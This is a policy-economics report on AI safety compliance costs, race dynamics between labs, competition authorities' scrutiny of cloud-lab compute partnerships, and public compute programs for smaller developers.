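Suppose a developer of any size needs a safety and compliance program that costs $10 million a year. That would pay for 25 specialists at $400,000 each, with nothing left for compute or outside testers.

| Measured against | Amount | Share taken by $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm's yearly revenue | $50 million | 20% |
| Yearly revenue at the American threshold | $500 million | 2% |
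| Large lab's yearly revenue | $50 billion | 0.02% |
| Startup's total funding | $20 million | 50% |
| Reflection AI's October 2025 round | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| Safe Superintelligence's two rounds | $3 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's funding, including its listing | About $257 billion | 0.004% |

Revenue is a poor measure of what a new lab can afford, because the lab may have none for years. A year of the program would cost about 0.5% of Reflection's $2 billion, or about two days' rent for its SpaceX chips. A lab in this position can't plausibly claim that it lacks the money to test its models.

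The startup with $20 million can't afford the program, but it couldn't train a frontier model anyway. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at the H100 prices used earlier. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on a draft of the California law, estimates the cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, which is still several times what the startup has raised.

The program is hardest to afford for a close follower, whose models are capable enough to need serious tests but whose profits are thin. Its $10 million cost equals 7% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year ($141 million). Z.ai, at its recent margin of about 25%, would have to sell another $40 million of model access to pay for it.

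Estimates of the burden also depend heavily on what spending the compliance costs are compared with. The Future Society divided its estimate of compliance costs by the total investment in a model, including buying the chips and a year of salaries. A lab that rents its chips pays much less for each run. The last column below instead divides by the rental price of the final training run.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of rent for the final run |
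|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 47% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 6% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 0.8% |

The rent column overstates the burden, because final runs account for a minority of research compute. If a developer spent one-eighth of its research compute on a 10²⁵ FLOP run, about the same proportion as Z.ai, its total research compute bill would be roughly $150 million, and compliance would add less than 1% to it. The 47% figure is more accurate for a university spin-off that trains one 10²⁴ FLOP model and little else. EU law now spares such a company most of these costs, because its model falls below the systemic-risk threshold.

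Compute prices probably matter much more to most new labs than compliance costs. In the earlier example, SpaceX's small-customer price added $38 million to a new lab's yearly rent, enough to pay for almost four of these programs.

### Do the rules protect the large labs?

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. People who apply this argument to AI usually reason that because compliance costs are largely fixed and the large labs support the rules, the rules protect those labs from competition. This conclusion also depends on smaller rivals having to bear the same costs, an assumption that often goes unstated.

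The first premise is about half right. Documentation costs the same for every model, and The Future Society's estimates of testing costs rise far more slowly than training compute. But monitoring costs grow with use, and testing and security costs grow with capability. A frontier lab therefore pays more than a follower, even if it pays a smaller share of its revenue.

Official estimates of the fixed cost of compliance are low. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters report every quarter on their activities and safety tests. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total and cover no more than 15 "well-resourced technology companies" (Federal Register, 2024). With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

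The real cost could be several times the official estimate. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes compliance estimates as notoriously unreliable. It uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours, but their guesses aren't obviously better than an official's. Even at ten times the official estimate, each company would pay $670,000, less than 1% of the cost of a training run large enough to trigger the reports.

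The large labs' lobbying record doesn't fit the second premise well. Google (2023) argued in a paper on the EU AI Act that any additional tier of rules should depend on a model's performance rather than its training compute, and that voluntary codes should settle the details. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said that the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports would be too burdensome. It asked for one or two reports a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. The department never finalised the rule.

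OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have helped large developers against smaller competitors only if those competitors were about to spend that much. Its fines could reach 10% of a model's training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For GPT-6 Astra, at the earlier estimate of $1.8 billion, that would be $180 million or $540 million. The law that California passed a year later caps fines at $1 million.

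Lawmakers narrowed the later bill, SB 53, in other ways too. An early version required annual outside audits but delayed them so that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes, according to a later Assembly analysis.

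Large AI companies' record on safety laws is mixed and varies by company and year. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires audits. But in 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. If large companies have captured the process, the clearest sign is that the rules cost them little. Such low-cost rules could be bad for safety, but they wouldn't keep anyone out of the market.

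The unstated premise is weakest in the United States because of the revenue exemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that even the original versions of the California and New York laws left out small developers. The argument is stronger in the EU, which has no such exemption. But even there, unless The Future Society's estimate is far too low, the systemic-risk duties would cost a lab with $2 billion a fraction of 1% of its funds.

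### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a common example of regulation that helped large firms. It took effect in May 2018 with few exemptions for small companies. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how the law changed which technology vendors websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site connected to.

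A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration rose 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher in December.

The study doesn't show that small vendors couldn't afford to comply. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its users for consent, which suggests that websites' decisions caused the change. A site that wanted to cut its legal risk may have kept Google because it expected Google to comply better, or because Google's product was better. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they couldn't tell whether the larger vendors used their position to charge more.

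It is also hard to say how long the effect would have lasted under strict enforcement. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors when they saw that no one was being fined. Vendor use had already been growing for years, which makes the GDPR's effect after seven months harder to measure than its effect in the first week.

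A bank that buys AI software could behave like those websites. If it worries about its own liability, it may choose a supplier with a published safety framework and an outside auditor over a new lab that the law exempts from both requirements. A lab with enough capital could pay for an audit voluntarily, and the extra sales might exceed the cost of the audit. A lab without the capital would be in the same position as the small web vendors.

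### Insurance and the limits of liability

Insurance normally lets a small firm replace the risk of a rare, huge loss with a regular payment. For AI, even the largest developers have trouble buying enough. Semafor reported that OpenAI had secured cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, and that the amount was disputed but could be as much as $300 million. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that New York uses in its definition of a catastrophic risk.

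Insurers lack reliable data on past AI incidents from which to calculate a premium, according to Econofact, an economics site. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the AI exclusions insurers are preparing could also hurt safety, because insurers often offer lower premiums to customers who manage their risks well.

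Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims themselves. Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. That is less than 1% of the cash Anthropic has had since its listing, but three-quarters of the money of a lab that had raised $2 billion. A large funding round therefore also works as a kind of insurance that a smaller developer can't buy elsewhere.

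A lack of money can also weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little financial incentive to prevent it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage for which its developer is liable. A developer with $250 billion could pay in full, so removing the risk would save it $10 million a year on average, and the illustrative safety program would just pay for itself. A lab with $2 billion can't lose more than that, so removing the risk would save it only $2 million a year, and the startup with $20 million would save only $20,000.

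The usual remedy is to require insurance, since the insurer would then charge the small lab for the whole risk. This requirement would become a barrier to entry if insurers refused to sell the insurance or charged newcomers far more because they had no track record.

### Paying for safety when rivals are close

A lab that can afford safety work may still decide against it, since delaying a release often costs more than the tests. Suppose a new model would raise a lab's sales by 10%, and the lab holds it back for a month to fix a dangerous fault. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion a month, the delay would cost about $570 million in sales, 57 times the cost of the $10 million program. A firm with $50 million in yearly revenue would lose about $400,000.

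The delay takes the same share of sales from both firms, but a lab with take-or-pay contracts must also keep paying for its compute. Anthropic's contracted payments average $5.9 billion a month over the year from October 2026. A smaller lab that rents by the month could return some of its chips. Large compute contracts help a lab earn enough to pay for safety, but they also make it more expensive to delay a release. This gives the lab an incentive to rush, though an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had done so because of its compute bill.

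*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the pressure that labs face from rivals. Each lab has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A lab gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the lab minds losing.

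Suppose every lab knows the others' skill and the leader is ahead by an amount d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore stays back only if

s ≤ d ÷ e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader sets s at 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If labs mind losing only half as much, s doubles to 0.4.

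More rivals usually mean a smaller lead. If the labs' skills fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1) for n labs, or a third with two labs and a sixth with five. With e = 1, going from two labs to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. These percentages are only as realistic as the assumption that one winner takes everything, but this increase is one reason some people worry that easier entry would make AI more dangerous.

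In this version of the model, though, only the distance between the top two labs matters. A developer that enters well behind them adds no pressure, so the model gives little reason to keep out followers and specialists. Large fixed payments might matter more, because losing hurts a lab that could go bankrupt if a rival took its customers more than it hurts a lab with few debts. In the model, this is equivalent to a higher e.

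Anthropic's prospectus shows some of this pressure. Anthropic says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This duty lets it spend money on safety that shareholders might prefer to keep, but doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

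Published comparisons suggest that richer developers do more safety work on average, with large exceptions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D. Meta had far more money than Z.ai or DeepSeek, so a lack of funds can't explain its grade. The index depends partly on what companies publish, which may favor companies with staff to document their safety work.

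Companies' responses to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice were also only weakly linked to their wealth. Mistral signed it in 2025, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

A follower with limited compute will sometimes give up capability for safety, as Moonshot did when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Filtering data costs little compared with building a cyber range. It also suits an open-weight developer, because users can't restore a missing skill just by switching off a safeguard, although someone with the right data could restore it by training the model further.

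Filtering caused a fairly small drop in performance. The filtered model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor from three months earlier, scoring far above that model's 33%.

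## What have competition authorities found, and what can they do?

Competition authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have been examining the ties between cloud companies and AI labs since 2023. Some inquiries concern partnerships in which a cloud company funded a lab, and others concern the whole cloud market. None of these authorities has ruled that one of these partnerships broke competition law. Most of their published evidence predates the largest compute contracts, which labs signed in 2025 and 2026.

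### Inside three partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to supply information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The results are in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on company documents up to September 2024.

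The cloud companies had less formal control than one might expect from the size of their investments. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. But at least one agreement let a cloud company's leaders advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the lab couldn't release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

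Much of the investment came back to the cloud companies as cloud spending. By late 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion, while Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. One cloud company saw little risk in building capacity for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

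Some partner labs received discounts much larger than the advertised ones, which were as high as 56% for certain Google chips on a three-year commitment. The FTC didn't study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so it couldn't tell whether the labs paid less because they were partners or because they bought a lot.

The partnerships also gave cloud companies information that an ordinary supplier wouldn't get. One received weekly revenue trends from its partner, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning future infrastructure. Smaller developers face a milder version of this problem when they sell their models through a cloud company's catalogue, because the cloud company can see how much customers use each model. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024.

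The documents include some direct evidence that large customers left less compute for others. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods and couldn't make long commitments. A cloud company also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. This evidence supports the idea that contract length matters as much as size. But it comes from an earlier shortage, and the FTC didn't know whether the startups' position had improved since.

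Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and soon afterwards the FTC's chairman, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible harms to competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that the study was quick and narrow, and that its own staff had said analyzing effects on competition was beyond its scope. That is a fair criticism of the report as evidence of harm, but it doesn't affect the descriptions of the contracts, which Ferguson thought were useful.

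Under Ferguson, the agency continued a wider investigation of Microsoft. Most of its questions in early 2025 concerned how Microsoft licenses software for use on cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the agency had demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The investigation covers AI products as well as cloud software.

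In September 2026, the FTC also confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. This investigation is about dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), so it probably won't reveal much about compute contracts.

### Were the partnerships mergers?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the partnerships counted as mergers. British law lets it review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which a minority stake can do. The businesses must also be large enough in the UK.

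| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | Cleared, September 2024 | It was a merger, but unlikely to harm competition much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger law, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Outside merger law, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
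| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger law, March 2025 | Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |

The Inflection decision had the widest reach because the CMA treated the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had hired most of the startup's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA's reasoning on Amazon is now out of date. Anthropic's UK sales were under £70 million then, but its worldwide revenue is now about $17 billion a quarter, so it would almost certainly pass the size test today. The CMA would still have to show that a new deal had given Amazon influence over Anthropic.

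The European Commission similarly decided in mid-2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. That September, it published a policy brief on competition in generative AI. According to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, the brief identified compute, cloud services, data, distribution and the cost of switching suppliers as ways large companies might shut out rivals. The brief surveyed risks and made no finding against any company.

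### The cloud inquiries

The CMA also spent 21 months investigating the UK cloud market. In its final decision in July 2025, it found that Microsoft and Amazon together received up to 70% of customers' cloud spending and that technical and commercial obstacles made it hard to change provider, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* reported that the CMA thought AI had only a limited influence on cloud competition at the time but expected that influence to grow, partly because cloud companies and model developers work closely together.

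According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page, the main recommendation was to consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding promises from the two companies on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out of a cloud, according to Tech Policy Press. The board also opened a strategic market status investigation of Microsoft's business software.

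The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the package would help make these markets "competitive and resilient", according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. But in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the omission of cloud infrastructure a surprise and asked whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers.

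The European Commission went further in November 2025 by opening three investigations under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This EU law imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. Two of the investigations concerned whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated as gatekeepers. The third concerned whether the DMA is suited to tackling unfair practices in cloud computing, according to HackerNoon's *European Commission Investigates Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Under DMA*, which relays a Reuters report.

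The European Commission's preliminary position is that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated gatekeepers for their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither cloud meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). One reason was that the companies' AI tools and partnerships influence which cloud customers choose, according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (2026). Both companies object. The Next Web expected a final decision by the end of 2026.

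The CMA's recommendation and the Commission's proposal both exclude Google's cloud because its market share is smaller. Yet Google has its own frontier lab and holds Anthropic's largest minimum cloud commitment. Authorities that choose companies by their share of all cloud computing may miss the ones that matter most to AI developers.

### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to AI developers and build their own models. If a developer's model takes customers from Google's Gemini, Google earns rent from the developer but loses sales of Gemini. Google might then make more money overall by treating the developer badly.

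A cloud company could favor its own lab by giving it the first chips from each delivery, or by charging outsiders more than its own lab pays. Poor service is harder to detect. The company could give a competitor slower connections between chips or take longer to repair them, and the competitor might never learn that others were getting better service.

None of this would be easy to prove. A company that uses its best chips itself may have the most valuable use for them, and may have built the data center for that purpose. According to Epoch AI's figures, about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, so Google doesn't keep everything for its own lab.

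Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company's incentive to give rivals poor service. The company runs an AI model, sells access to firms that make applications, and also sells its own application. It first sets an access price and a quality of service, such as speed and reliability, for itself and each rival. The rivals then decide whether to enter, how much effort to put into their applications and what to charge, and customers choose among the applications.

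Worse service makes a rival's application less attractive, so some of its customers move to the supplier's own application. But some rivals close or take their business elsewhere, and the supplier loses their access fees. It chooses the quality gap that balances these effects:

gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + r) − F ÷ q] ÷ γ

Here α is how much the supplier's service matters to an application's quality, m is the profit margin on the supplier's own application, S is that application's market share, and r is the market share of each rival. q is the quality of service that rivals receive, and γ measures how quickly the cost of better service rises. F is the product of the access price, the chance that a rival enters, and how strongly that chance depends on quality.

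Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 0.8, m and γ are 1, the supplier has half the market, each rival has a tenth, and F is 0.014. The supplier would then give itself a quality of 0.2 and its rivals 0.1. It can hurt them without raising the access price. A higher price narrows the quality gap, because the supplier then loses more when a rival leaves.

The result depends heavily on whether rivals can leave. With market shares held fixed, doubling rivals' sensitivity to quality would double F and cut the gap by about half, to 0.05. At about 3.4 times the original sensitivity, the gap would disappear. Besanson similarly argues that software that sends requests to whichever supplier is best makes it less profitable for a supplier to mistreat its customers.

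Switching costs work in the opposite direction. In a two-period version of the model, the supplier treats everyone equally until rivals have built their products around its service, then lowers quality until they are almost willing to leave. If a rival could earn $10 million with another supplier but would have to spend $3 million to switch, its current supplier could push its profit down to about $7 million.

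A supplier can also withhold its best model from rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. A security startup outside that group would have had to compete using a weaker model. Besanson accepts that restricted access can be justified on safety grounds if the supplier publishes its reasons, doesn't exclude competitors for commercial gain, and explains what would allow a wider release. He thinks Anthropic met these conditions, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

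His estimates for particular companies are much less convincing than the mechanism. He puts the quality gap at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, and calls these figures illustrative. But with the values he gives, the positive part of the formula can't exceed 0.16 for Google or 0.19 for OpenAI, whatever the market shares. He also treats Microsoft as having no foundation model, although the FTC lists Microsoft's Phi models. He found no public evidence that Anthropic was favoring its own coding product over rivals that use its models.

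The model covers application makers that buy access to an AI model. It applies only by analogy to labs that rent chips, whose contracts change the supplier's incentives. A lab with a take-or-pay contract can't stop paying because the service has become a little slower, so the supplier loses less by mistreating it. But Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in June, so it would bear part of any harm it did to the company. A newcomer with no cloud company among its investors lacks that protection.

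Putting two stages of production under one owner can also help customers. In a two-period economic model by Xu and colleagues, a merger between an AI developer and the firm that adapts its model removes the fee between them. Customers gain if experience with that model makes adapting it much cheaper. If experience matters less, they can lose, because the merged firm no longer uses a rival model that would be cheaper to adapt. The analysis doesn't cover cloud companies and labs, but it shows why a ban on all such combinations would be hard to justify.

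### Exclusivity has eased as the contracts have grown

The main evidence against widespread foreclosure is that the leading labs now buy from several competing clouds. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, and the companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. OpenAI has since signed very large contracts with Oracle and Amazon.

Anthropic was using Amazon and Google in 2024, and has since added Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google have grown from at least $7 billion to $231.3 billion, but neither company is its only supplier.

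Cloud companies also serve several competing labs. Microsoft hosts OpenAI and Anthropic, and by March 2026 it had added Claude to its Copilot office assistant, which had relied on OpenAI's models. Besanson attributes the change to competition and regulatory pressure. Google rents compute to Anthropic, Meta and Safe Superintelligence, all of which compete with its own lab.

Some technical ties that used to be strong have loosened too. According to the FTC, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving them 17 months later. The staff report also noted that customers could use Google's AI chips only through Google's cloud. Anthropic now leases some of those chips from a separate company and will run them outside Google's cloud.

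All this makes it riskier for a cloud company to mistreat a leading lab, which could place its next order elsewhere. It gives much less protection to a lab that needs 1,000 chips and can't interest several suppliers. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that many competing models can still depend on the same few clouds and chip makers.

The end of exclusivity could even make entry harder in one respect. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have all invested in Anthropic, so a newcomer that competes with Anthropic may find that all of them have a financial interest in its rival.

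### Which tools would reach a large contract?

Most competition tools were not designed for non-exclusive compute contracts. For example, a lab might reserve a gigawatt of computing capacity from a cloud company for five years while also buying from other clouds, and the cloud company could still serve other labs.

Merger review probably wouldn't apply, because the lab is buying a service and nobody is acquiring a business. It might still not apply if the cloud company also took a minority stake, because American companies normally have to notify the authorities in advance only when they buy voting shares or assets, and European merger law requires a lasting change of control. An earlier FTC study found that five large technology companies made 616 deals they did not have to report, including 94 above the size threshold. American authorities can challenge an unreported share purchase that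 harms competition, but they have to find out about it. They would also have to show that the shares caused the harm, which may instead come from the compute contract.

An abuse-of-dominance case requires a dominant company. OpenAI had only 10–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so it would be hard to call it a dominant buyer. A large cloud company is a more plausible target, but the contract leaves it free to supply others. American courts also rarely object to exclusive contracts that cover less than about 30–40% of a market. A large minimum purchase can work like an exclusive contract if it covers nearly everything a customer needs, but Anthropic's minimum with Amazon is only about 12% of its total obligations.

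Authorities could still bring such a case against a cloud company that used its position to mistreat a competitor. Besanson estimates that these cases take five to ten years, by which time the chips in dispute would be obsolete. That is too slow to help a newcomer that can't train its model this year.

Interoperability rules apply to contracts of any size and would help a customer that wanted to leave for technical reasons. The EU's Data Act will ban charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027. But a lab with a take-or-pay contract would still owe the agreed payments after moving its data for free, and it would have to rewrite any software made for one type of chip if its new provider used another.

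Egress fees are also small for many AI developers. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 would take up around 60 terabytes as text. Moving that text out of a cloud at typical list prices of 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte would cost about $3,000 to $5,400. Developers that work with video or keep many versions of their data would pay much more.

A duty not to discriminate addresses the problem more directly, because it concerns how a supplier treats everyone else. Besanson proposes that large AI suppliers offer similar customers fair terms and the same quality of service they give their own products. An auditor would send identical requests through the supplier's own application and its public service at the same times of day for several months, then compare speed and error rates. The proposal would allow some difference, since no test can make the two routes exactly alike.

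For compute, this duty would stop a cloud company from giving a small lab slower connections because the lab competes with the company's own models. It probably wouldn't entitle that lab to the same price as Anthropic, because Besanson's proposal allows volume discounts, and a customer that wants 1,000 chips for a year isn't in a similar position to one that wants half a million for five years. The duty would also need a rule for allocating chips in a shortage, or the cloud company could comply by making all customers wait equally long.

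Existing laws contain only parts of such a duty. The DMA would forbid a gatekeeper from using its business customers' private data to compete with them, which addresses one of the FTC staff's main concerns. But its requirement of fair access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud services. The main American law on price discrimination, the Robinson–Patman Act, covers goods but not services, so it doesn't apply to rented chips.

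This contract has no exclusivity terms, so limits on exclusivity would not change it. Such limits could still be useful for narrower terms, such as the requirement that a lab offer each new model on its partner's cloud as soon as it offers it elsewhere. To affect the contract itself, an authority could protect the lab's right to sublet. The lab could then sublet spare capacity to smaller developers and still plan ahead. This would help only when the lab had chips to spare, as some labs did in November 2026, and not at the height of a shortage.

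Authorities can also collect the evidence missing from the public record. The FTC could order cloud companies to report the prices that large and small customers pay for comparable compute, the delivery dates, and the requests the companies turned down. The order could also cover neoclouds and SpaceX, which the FTC's first study left out.

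## Would public compute and shared safety testing help smaller developers?

Besides enforcing competition law, governments can give smaller developers computing time or share the cost of testing their models for dangerous abilities. Public compute is already useful to specialists, but most programs are tiny compared with a frontier lab's contracts. Shared testing saves well-funded labs little money, though it could make their models safer.

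### Four public programs

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the government guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government has promised another £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030. Computing time is free, but users have to apply for it. First-time users can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, and small companies that haven't yet launched their product can get up to 20,000. Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, separately offered startups up to 1 million hours each, according to its *Procurement* page.

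The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) works more like a broker. Since January 2024, it has linked researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making the pilot permanent. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center (Bruch, 2026), but the center won't buy hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. NSF promises "practical pathways" for startups and small businesses in NAIRR's next phase, though NAIRR has mostly served researchers and educators.

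California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, created a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027, but it didn't provide money for chips.

The EU's 19 "AI factories", which are attached to its supercomputers, serve startups, small companies and public bodies. The EU now wants up to seven much larger gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

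The table compares these programs with one frontier contract, Anthropic's deal for Google chips at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. The power figures are rough. OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025, while a site full of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would need nearly 4 kilowatts per chip.

| Program | Size | Approximate power | Share of the Anthropic deal |
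|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Isambard-AI and Dawn | 6,472 chips | 7 MW | 0.5% |
| UK, target for 2030 | 20 times the 2025 capacity | Up to 145 MW | Up to 10% |
| US, regional hubs | $100 million | 2.6 MW, if it all went on building | 0.2% |
| EU, seven gigafactories | At least 600,000 chips | 700–2,300 MW | 50–160% |
| California, CalCompute | None yet | – | – |

The UK's £1 billion would pay for only about 35 megawatts at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. To meet its target, the government would need chips that do several times more work for the same money, which is plausible by 2030.

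### What could a developer train?

A grant of 1 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI equals 114 chips running for a year. It would be worth $2 million at the $2 an hour used earlier for training costs, or $6.5 million at the late November price of an H200. At 30% of peak speed, those chips could do about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of what Thinking Machines Lab needed for the first stage of training Inkling. That is enough to train many specialized models, and far more than most companies need to adapt another developer's model.

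A developer using all of Isambard-AI could complete Inkling's first stage in about eleven weeks. The UK could therefore support a close follower, but it would have to turn away most other users for months. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 18 years on the same machine.

Most British startups that apply for public compute ask for modest amounts. Over 200 applicants requested a total of more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was about 335,000 chip-hours, or 38 chips for a year. Together, though, the requests equalled 1.4 years of Isambard-AI's entire capacity, so even developers with modest needs can't all get time. The fund responded by doubling the compute it offers.

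A gigafactory could support a developer close behind the frontier, and perhaps one attempt at the frontier itself. With 100,000 chips no faster than H100s, it could finish a training run like GPT-6 Astra's in about a year, and newer chips would take much less time. But governments won't control most of that capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private companies must pay to build the sites, while the EU and its member states promise to buy computing time later. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them.

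Anthropic's suppliers use the same mechanism, but here governments are the tenant whose promised payments reassure lenders, and their promise is much weaker. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. The minimum match from member states brings the total to €2 billion, or 7% of the planned €30 billion. The EU will pay at most €100 million for each of the four smaller sites in the first phase, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

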